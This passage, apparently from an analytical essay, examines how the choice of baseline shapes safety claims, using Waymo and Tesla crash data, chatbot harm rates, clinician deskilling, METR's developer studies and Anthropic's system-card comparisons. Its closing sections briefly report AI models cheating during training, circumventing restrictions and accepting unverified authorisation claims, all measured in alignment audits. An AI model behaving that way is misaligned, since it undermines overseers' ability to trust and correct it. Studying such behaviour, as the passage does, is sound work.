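The human baseline also depends on time of day. In San Francisco, Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, while ordinary drivers drove 24.1% of theirs in those hours. Chen and colleagues found that matching Waymo's hours, but not its locations, raised the human baseline by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. But they had to use 2016 traffic data that covered only San Francisco, and they couldn't match location and time together.

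A later Waymo study did both. In *Do time of day and day of week matter...?*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined 2023 crash records from four counties with detailed traffic volumes from the data company Inrix, and compared these with 127 million Waymo miles up to September 2025. Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 am, at 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), those hours account for 1.5% of human mileage and four times that share of Waymo's.

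Human drivers with the same mix of places and times as Waymo's cars would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population, depending on the type of crash. Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the human baseline for this and found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, 86% fewer airbag crashes and 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Without the adjustment, the 82% would have been between 69% and 75%. Waymo's cars would still have looked much safer than human drivers, but an adjustment of this size could create or erase a 30% advantage.

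Waymo estimates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had with the same mix of driving, and more than half of that reduction, 189 crashes, came between 8 pm and 4 am. If the company grew mainly by adding daytime commuters, its cars would prevent fewer crashes per mile, even if they drove as well as before at every hour.

The factor of 1.41 to 1.71 already includes location, so applying it on top of the 18% to 29% would count location twice. It also doesn't apply to Waymo's main public results, which Waymo still adjusts only for location. Leaving out the time of day should make Waymo look slightly worse than it is, but the main results and the time-of-day study both give 82% for injuries, though they use different crash years and mileage.

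### What the adjustment needs and what it leaves out

This kind of matching needs crash counts and mileage broken down in the same way. Crash counts are usually easy to break down, because police note the time and place of nearly every crash they record. Mileage is harder, because the official American figures are annual averages for each road and don't show how traffic varies by hour. Researchers also need the company's own mileage by location.

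Several differences remain after the adjustment. Waymo suspends service in heavy fog and rain, and there are no data on how many miles people drive in such weather. Chen and colleagues also list season and the unequal coverage of small local roads as differences. One of their cells can contain both a quiet street and a dangerous junction, and they point out that large cells tend to bring the adjusted baseline closer to the unadjusted one.

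Empty cars are another unmatched factor that biases injury comparisons. Jang (2026) measured their effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. In the reported crashes, 52% of the driverless cars were empty. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people on board, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. The comparison is still imperfect, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

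Jang's study avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the types of crashes that occur, which lets it cover every company that reports to the federal regulator. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. But shares can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same shares.

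### Tesla and the easy miles

Road type matters even more than location within a city. Across the 50 largest American urban areas, Waymo's researchers found that human drivers had 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. If a fleet with the same ratio drove only on surface streets and then moved 40% of its miles to freeways, its fatal crash rate would fall by 23% without it driving any better on either.

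The problem is especially serious for Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, steers and brakes the car while a human driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and they use it most on highways, where all cars crash less often.

Tesla's most detailed published figures are in a dashboard it prepared for European regulators, Tesla's *Article 39*. They cover North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one in which an airbag or a similar one-use restraint deploys, and the comparator is Teslas that people drove manually, with safety features such as automatic emergency braking:

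| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |

On all roads combined, FSD has 0.200 major collisions per million miles and manual driving has 0.507, a 61% reduction. When both rates are weighted to the same mix of roads, the reduction is 48% using the manual drivers' mix and 49% using FSD's. In the multiples that Tesla prefers for its advertising, FSD goes from 2.5 times as safe as manual driving to a little under twice as safe. FSD has the lower rate on every type of road, so no mix applied to both can reverse the result.

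Tesla's European claim shrinks in the same way. According to the news site EVwire, Tesla advertises FSD as 4.1 times safer than manual driving in Europe, based on multiples of 5.1 on highways and 2.7 elsewhere. If both are compared on the same mix of roads, the overall multiple is 3.1 to 3.4. But FSD had only 12 collisions in the European data, so even allowing only for chance, the true multiple behind the 4.1 could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 8.

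Changes in use can also hide progress. The highway share of FSD driving fell from 68% in 2024 to 63% in 2025, which Tesla attributes to a major software release at the end of 2024. The rate of major collisions fell by 20% overall between the two years, and by 26% to 29% on a constant road mix. The overall drop was smaller because drivers had started to trust the software on harder roads. The 2024 rate is based on just 106 collisions, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

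*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the shift has continued, with non-highway driving rising from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 collision rates, that change alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%. Motorhead argues that miles per collision have fallen significantly and cites federal data in which airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance rose in a year by 186% off the highway and 160% on it. The shift away from highways can't explain the rise in highway crashes. Growth in mileage could, but the federal crash data don't include miles.

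Splitting the results by road type doesn't fully correct for FSD being used in easier conditions. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the engineer Philip Koopman gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes the software switch off, so the human drives the dangerous stretch and it doesn't count in FSD's record. The true advantage is therefore probably smaller than 48%, though nobody outside Tesla can tell by how much.

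Koopman also objects that Tesla's November 2025 report did not clearly define "highway". The definition matters because roads called highways can have very different death rates. In one set of Pennsylvania data, state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times as many deaths per mile as the state's turnpike. The European dashboard defines its four road types more clearly, which partly answers this objection.

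Tesla's headline comparison is weaker than any of these because its baseline is the average American vehicle. In the October 2026 version, as Motorhead reports it, FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Teslas have much of that advantage even when people drive them. *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada, 2026) reports Tesla's figures of one major collision per 660,000 miles for the American average and one per 855,000 for manually driven Teslas without active safety features. Manually driven Teslas with those features have roughly one per 2 million miles in the European dashboard.

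Tesla partly constructs the American baseline by road type itself, because government data don't split collisions and miles the way Tesla does. It takes the national rate and divides it between highways and other roads in the proportions it sees among its own manually driven cars. This assumes that other cars have the same pattern of risk as Teslas, which doesn't seem to be true. Koopman notes that in Tesla's figures for non-highway roads, even Teslas built before 2014 went 776,000 miles per major collision, against 505,000 for the supposed national average.

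Two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, raised these complaints in a June 2026 letter to the federal road-safety regulator (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They added that Tesla compares its own airbag crashes with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. They asked the regulator to make companies disclose miles, road type and operating conditions, which are needed to standardise the rates.

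### What people ask chatbots and agents to do

AI developers face the same problem with less data. Only the developer can see what people use a chatbot for, and conversations have no ready-made category comparable to road type.

OpenAI published some of the relevant shares in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated how often users of its chatbot show signs of serious distress or dependence:

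| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures measure how often risky situations arise, so they correspond to the weights wᵢ. Calculating a harm rate would also require knowing what share of those conversations ChatGPT handled badly.

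Even a small share of use can greatly affect the overall failure rate. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 5% of messages with suicidal signs and 0.001% of all others. If messages with suicidal signs make up 0.05% of the total, the chatbot mishandles 35 messages in every million, 25 of which show those signs. Doubling their share to 0.10% would barely show on a chart of what people use the chatbot for, but it would raise the number of mishandled messages to 60 per million, an increase of 71%.

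There is good evidence that the mix of uses has changed, but less evidence that it has moved towards distress. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of consumer use in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Most private use is harmless, and only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI's figures on distress are a single estimate, so they can't show a trend.

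The shift towards agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering, is clearer. Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* report found that the share of conversations in which users hand its Claude model a whole task, with little back and forth, rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Anthropic's coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

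The growth of agents can also change the mix of requests that ordinary chatbots receive. Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, and they suggest that programmers may have moved to coding tools and agents. If those requests were mostly harmless, losing them would raise the chatbot's harm rate per message even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

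### Per message, per user or per task

A mile is an obvious unit of exposure for a car, but an AI developer can count harm per message, per user or per task, and the three rates can move in different directions.

OpenAI's figures for emotional attachment show how much the rate per message can differ from the rate per user. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. If 0.03% of messages show heightened attachment and 0.15% of users send them, each of those users sends about five such messages a week. If five times as many people had sent one such message each, the rate per message would have been the same, but the rate per user would have been five times as high.

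Now suppose a developer releases a new model, and its 1,000 users begin to give it longer tasks:

| In one week | Old model | New model | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 20 of 20,000 | 40 of 50,000 | 20% lower |
| Users affected | 20 of 1,000 | 15 of 1,000 | 25% lower |
| Tasks affected | 20 of 4,000 | 25 of 2,500 | 100% higher |

The new model is safer per message and per user but twice as risky per task. The number of harmful messages has also doubled, and fewer people now receive them. A developer could truthfully advertise the 20%, and a critic could just as truthfully cite the doubling from the same log files.

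For agents, the rate per step can be especially misleading. If each step of a task has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the steps are independent, the probability that a task of *n* steps causes harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, a five-step task causes harm about 0.05% of the time and a 200-step task about 2% of the time. If a new agent halves the risk per step but people give it 200-step tasks instead of the five-step tasks they gave the old one, the risk per task rises from 0.05% to 1%, about twentyfold. In practice errors tend to cluster, which makes the increase smaller. A fair per-task comparison would have to match tasks by length, as Waymo's researchers matched miles by place and hour.

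## Human performance once people work with AI

AI can change the human baseline that evaluators measure it against. Doctors and programmers increasingly work with the same kind of AI that evaluators want to compare them with, which can change how skilled they are and whether they will agree to work without it. Waymo's taxis, by contrast, have little effect on how well other people drive.

### Which human, and for which decision

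"Better than a human" can refer to four different people, and each comparison informs a different decision:

| Human comparator | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Has never used AI | Adding AI to the work of people who don't yet have it |
| Uses AI regularly but is working without it | Removing AI, or planning for the day it fails |
| Is working with AI | Replacing people who already use AI |
| Lacks their usual tools | None of these directly; it shows what people can do from memory and reasoning alone |

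Suppose a clinic's doctors already use diagnostic software, and the clinic is considering letting the software work alone. It should compare the software alone with doctors who use it, because those are the doctors it would be replacing. Software that outperforms unaided doctors could still do worse than doctors who use it.

Once AI is one of someone's usual tools, an experimenter who forbids it tests that person both as a regular AI user without AI and as a person without their usual tools.

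Let *u* be the success rate of people who have never used AI, *r* the rate of regular users working without it, and *w* the rate of people working with it. Then

w − r = (w − u) + (u − r)

The left side is what a clinic measures if all its staff use AI and it compares the jobs they do with AI to the jobs they do without it. On the right, w − u is the gain from adopting AI, and u − r is the skill people lost by using it. If people lose skill, the clinic's measurement overstates the gain from adoption. If they learn from using AI, u − r is negative and the measurement understates the gain.

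### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known attempt to measure all three rates comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

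Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published the study in 2025 in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. As Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021 and then randomised examinations, by date, to be done with or without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

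The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* also gives the rate for examinations with AI:

| Examinations | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it was introduced (*u*) | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it was introduced (*r*) | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI (*w*) | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Whether AI appears to help or harm adenoma detection depends on the baseline. The share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas was about 3 percentage points higher with AI than without it in the same months, but about 3 points lower than the same group's share before AI arrived. In the formula above, this is 2.96 = −3.09 + 6.05, where 6.05 is the fall in the group's share without AI.

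Chance could explain either of those 3-point differences. The rough 95% interval for detection with AI runs from 1.5 points worse to 7.5 points better than the later baseline, and from 7.5 points worse to 1.4 points better than the earlier one. Only the fall in detection without AI is statistically clear, with an interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

If the fall reflects a real loss of skill, it affects how doctors should read earlier trials. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials, with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. The Polish study's senior author, Yuichi Mori, suggested to The ASCO Post that doctors in the control groups of such trials may already have lost some skill through using AI. In the extreme case where all of them had lost the full six points, their rate without that loss would have been 42.7%, and AI's advantage would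 have been 2 points instead of 8. Zhou notes that testing the idea would mean checking whether the control-group doctors in each trial had used the software before.

### What else could explain the fall

The centres randomised examinations only after they introduced the software, so the comparison of the months before and after is observational. Other changes over that period could have lowered the detection rate.

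The patients differed between the two periods, with women making up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one. This difference can't explain the fall, because men are more likely to have adenomas, so the later group should have had more of them. After adjustment for patient characteristics, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period, compared with 27% before adjustment. But the researchers could adjust only for characteristics they had recorded. Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned.

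Workload is harder to rule out because the paper doesn't report withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. If doctors hurried because the centres became busier, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

A change in patients or workload would probably have affected the examinations with AI too. In that case, the detection rate would have fallen to 22.4% anyway, and the software would have raised it by 3 points. If the doctors lost skill instead, introducing the software lowered the detection rate by 3 points even in examinations that used it. The three detection rates fit both explanations, but the two explanations would lead a clinic to opposite conclusions about whether to buy the software.

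It is also unclear how much harm the fall did. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods. They found 6 cancers before and 8 after. There is no sign here that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, but the numbers are too small to detect a modest change.

Other doctors responded in letters to the journal. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that when a tool reliably does a task, people practise it less and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. They want hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and to schedule periods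 with the software switched off. That would give a hospital *w* and *r*, but it can measure *u* only before it introduces AI.

In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. For a possible mechanism, they pointed to an eye-tracking study in which doctors who had the software moved their eyes over less of the screen, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something.

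### Later studies that found no loss

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

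| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the others. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The less experienced group's apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor performed each examination. The three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start performed only 56 of that group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

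This is weaker evidence against the Polish result than it first appears. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had older patients in the last phase, and older patients tend to have more polyps. These doctors had also gained well over a year of practice since the first phase. Either change could have hidden a loss. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which the Polish researchers counted if they were adenomas.

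More importantly, the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations while the researchers measured them in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. If so, the Polish figure would describe what happens when the software suddenly fails, and the Norwegian figure what happens some months after a hospital stops using it.

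A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors also alternated between examinations with and without AI. Their detection without AI did not decline, and in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) the researchers suggest that doctors with higher detection rates may have learned from the software. Critics had noted that examinations without AI found more invasive cancers than those with it (1.8% against 0.7%). The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between patients that their matching missed, which also make their other comparisons less certain.

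On balance, the evidence does not show that detection software permanently worsens doctors' performance. A temporary effect remains possible, and a difference of three points in either direction would be enough to reverse a claim about the software's benefit.

Measuring the effect will become harder as doctors without any experience of AI become rarer. People who learn with AI from the start have no earlier period to compare with, so researchers need a separate group who trained without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison and reported that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better independent work than those who had trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors.

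### Programmers who won't work without AI

Another problem is that people who regularly use AI may refuse to take part in experiments that compare work with and without it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the same kind of experiment on software developers twice and found that the second one no longer worked. Both experiments measured speed rather than harm, but safety researchers use the same design whenever they compare people with and without AI, for instance in trials of whether a chatbot helps with dangerous tasks.

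*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment, which took place between February and June 2025. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the reduction had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

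METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but warned that both figures were unreliable. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one. Some people and tasks were also missing from the experiment, which was a more serious problem than the width of these intervals.

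More developers than before declined to join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said AI could finish such tasks in 2 hours, compared with 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, an experiment will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose developers have 100 tasks, each of which takes 10 hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 50% on the other half, so the average saving is 30%. If the developers withhold 40 of the 50 tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will contain 50 tasks with a 10% saving and 10 with a 50% saving, and will find an average saving of about 17%. Random assignment doesn't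 correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only among the tasks that developers submit. The experiment also underestimates the saving if AI enthusiasts refuse to join.

Unfinished tasks cause a further bias. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if METR had forbidden AI on it, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers give up mainly on the slowest tasks, the tasks they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

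METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate how much AI helped, though it can't say by how much. It also can't attribute all the missing data to developers' reluctance to work without AI, because it had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Measurements of how long tasks took had also become less reliable, because developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while the agent was running.

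A reanalysis of METR's data gives some support to METR's explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So AI seems to have helped more on the kind of task that developers said they were withholding, although TFD didn't calculate the uncertainty in that difference. TFD also made a rough estimate by assuming that half the data was missing and that AI would have helped unusually much in the missing half. This raised the figure to 20%, but TFD chose assumptions that favoured a high number and did not offer it as a best guess.

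The experiment's design hardly changed between early and late 2025, but the baseline did. By the second experiment, many of the developers were used to working with AI, so doing a task without it meant giving up one of their usual tools. The difference between the two results may come partly from better AI, as METR believes, and partly from a change in which developers were willing to work without AI and on which tasks.

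METR proposed several ways around this:

- Shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, could persuade more people to follow the rules.
- With fixed tasks, developers could not withhold the ones they would hate to do by hand. METR had originally let them choose so that the work would be their own.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the selection of tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more developers to detect the same effect.
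- Records of real work, careful questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone avoid the need to forbid AI.

None of these methods can measure developers as they were in early 2025. Questionnaires have another weakness, since the developers in the first experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

### When the human answers come from a chatbot

METR's developers told researchers that they didn't want to work without AI. Paid participants in online studies may use it without saying so. This matters because many human baselines come from crowd workers, who do small tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and earn more if they work faster.

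In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) measured how many crowd workers were using language models within months of ChatGPT's release. They paid workers to summarise the abstracts of research papers, recorded their keystrokes and used a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot, so the share may have been lower for other tasks.

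A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated language model use at around 30% when workers received no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. The machine-assisted answers were good but similar, so they can also make people look more alike than they are.

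These estimates predate today's chatbots, which are far better and more common. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect such data, describes undisclosed chatbot use as a continuing threat to studies that need authentic human answers. Researchers have responded with explicit instructions and technical obstacles, and some have moved the work in-house.

The effect on a baseline is easy to calculate if one knows how many people cheat. Let *h* be the error rate of people working alone, *k* the error rate of the chatbot they use, and *c* the share of answers that come from it. The measured human error rate is

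b = (1 − c)h + ck

Suppose people working alone get 20% of questions wrong and the chatbot gets 5% wrong. If 40% of the "human" answers come from the chatbot, the measured baseline is a 14% error rate. An AI system with a 4% error rate would then appear to make 71% fewer errors than people, when the true figure is 80%. Halving the cheating, so that 20% of the answers came from the chatbot, would raise the baseline to 17% and the apparent advantage to 76%. If the share stayed at 40% but participants switched to a chatbot with a 1% error rate, the baseline would fall to 12.4% and the apparent advantage to 68%, even though neither the people nor the assessed system had changed.

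If the chatbot is worse than people at the task, contamination lowers the human baseline instead, and the system under assessment looks better than it should.

Supervising participants in a laboratory can stop them from using chatbots during a study, but it doesn't ensure that they have never used one. Most participants may be regular users working without AI, like the Polish endoscopists with the software switched off. Researchers have to ask participants how much they use AI in ordinary life to know which group they are measuring.

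### What tools the doctor should have

Microsoft's studies of medical diagnosis show how much the human's other tools matter. Its system, MAI-DxO, imitates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and order tests one step at a time. In June 2025, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) posted *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which tested an early version on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the system solved 85% of them, while a group of 21 American and British doctors solved 19.9%. But the doctors, all generalists, had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI.

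Microsoft announced a new version of the study, published in the journal Science, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). This time some doctors had reference materials. Park (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, gives these results:

| Cases | Doctors' tools | Doctors correct | MAI-DxO correct | Ratio of wrong diagnoses, AI to doctors |
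|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | No references | 22% | 83% | 0.22 |
| Very hard journal cases | Textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% | 0.27 |
| Emergency admissions | Not stated | 47% | 80% | 0.38 |

Between 2025 and 2026, the headline claim for Microsoft's diagnostic AI tool fell from about four times as accurate as doctors to "more than twice as accurate" (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). The tool's accuracy on the hard cases had barely changed, and the claim fell mainly because the newer comparison let doctors look things up.

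Counting wrong diagnoses instead of correct ones makes the claim look steadier. MAI-DxO made 78% fewer wrong diagnoses than doctors without references and 73% fewer than doctors with textbooks and web search. On the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary practice, it made 62% fewer.

There can be good reasons to test doctors without their usual tools. The hard cases are published, so a doctor with a search engine might find the answer instead of working it out. Some of the cases may also have been in the AI's training data. A test without references can show whether a system reasons through a case better than a doctor relying on memory. But doctors in hospitals can look things up, so this test doesn't show whether a hospital should replace them with AI.

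Even the doctors with references lacked the help of specialists or teams, to whom real hospitals pass such difficult cases. Park reports this objection from the technology news site TechCrunch, which pointed out that the doctors were internists and general practitioners. Allowing web search also makes it harder to tell whether the doctors worked without AI, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results.

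For a hospital whose doctors already use AI, the relevant comparison is with a doctor using a system like MAI-DxO, and none of these figures measures that doctor's accuracy. Suppose such a doctor corrected a quarter of the system's wrong diagnoses but wrongly overruled 5% of its correct ones. The doctor would be right in 0.95 × 83% + 0.25 × 17%, or about 83% of the hard cases. A system that is more than twice as accurate as a doctor with textbooks would then have no advantage over a doctor who uses it. If doctors wrongly overruled it less often or corrected more of its mistakes, replacing them with the system would make diagnosis less accurate. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If the study records what doctors decide before and after they see the system's answer, it could replace these assumed rates with measured ones.

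## Safer than the previous model

Comparing a new AI model with an older one avoids some of the problems with human baselines. The old model's skill doesn't change over time, and its developer can run the same test on both models. Developers publish many such comparisons in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models.

"The previous model" can still mean several things. Anthropic released a string of models in its Claude family during 2026. It offers the most capable one under two names: Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards, is for vetted users. At four of the year's releases, Anthropic compared the new model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developer intends) with that of earlier ones:

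| Release in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Best-aligned model so far, by a significant margin |
| June | Mythos 5 | About level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview |
| July | Opus 5 | Best so far on the main behavioural test |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, slightly behind Opus 5 |

The September comparison in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could be reported as an improvement or a decline, depending on which older model is used as the baseline. A customer who upgrades from Mythos 5 gets a better-behaved model, but one who switches from Opus 5 gets a slightly worse-behaved one. The July claim also depends on the baseline. Anthropic listed Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 as models that Opus 5 had beaten, but did not list Mythos Preview, which it had placed slightly ahead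 of Mythos 5 a month earlier.

### What a shared test cancels

The main behavioural test is Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. One AI model, the investigator, puts the model being tested into simulated situations, such as a user asking for help with fraud or a task that tempts it to ignore its instructions. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen kinds of behaviour. In September the audit used about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and about 4,100 sessions for each model.

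The scores mean little by themselves, so Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. The averages depend on which scenarios Anthropic happened to write, and the judge scores every transcript for every behaviour, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda.

Using the same scenarios also makes the comparison more precise. If each model's scores vary between scenarios with variance σ², and the two models' scores on the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, then the difference between their averages over *n* scenarios has a variance of

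2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

If each model were tested on separate scenarios, the correlation ρ between their results would be zero. If they are tested on the same scenarios and tend to fail on the same ones, with ρ at 0.75, the standard error of the difference is half as large. Getting the same reduction with separate scenarios would take four times as many.

Using the same judge for both models also cancels some errors, but which ones depends on whether the models are compared by ratio or by difference. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 5 sessions per 1,000 and the new one in 1. A judge that misses half of all misbehaviour will record 2.5 and 0.5, so the measured reduction is still 80%, but the absolute difference shrinks from 4 to 2. A judge that catches all misbehaviour but also wrongly flags 5 sessions per 1,000 will record 10 and 6, so the difference is still 4, but the reduction appears to be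 only 40%.

Comparisons between versions can also reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. Mythos 5.1 accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did, and it more often followed instructions to state things it had treated as false elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model improved on Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A single overall score could hide or exaggerate such changes, depending on the mix of requests it covers.

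Anthropic also uses its experience with older models as evidence about new ones. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk from Mythos Preview, argues that months of heavy use had revealed no hidden, consistently harmful goals in earlier models, so a model trained in a similar way probably had none either. But it gives this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a larger advance in capability over its predecessor than earlier new models had been. The argument is therefore weakest for large jumps in capability, when a developer has the most reason to worry.

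### Three claims about Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September system card contains three claims that Mythos 5.1 misbehaves less than earlier models, and the evidence for them differs in kind:

| Claim | Old models run again? | Same tests? | Same grader? | Same settings and safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less misaligned than Mythos 5 in the audit | Apparently | Same scenarios, different conversations | Yes, Mythos 5 | Broadly |
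| Less successful cheating during training | No | Only in part | Yes, Opus 4.8 | No |
| Probably circumvents restrictions less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own use | No | No, real work | Unclear | No |

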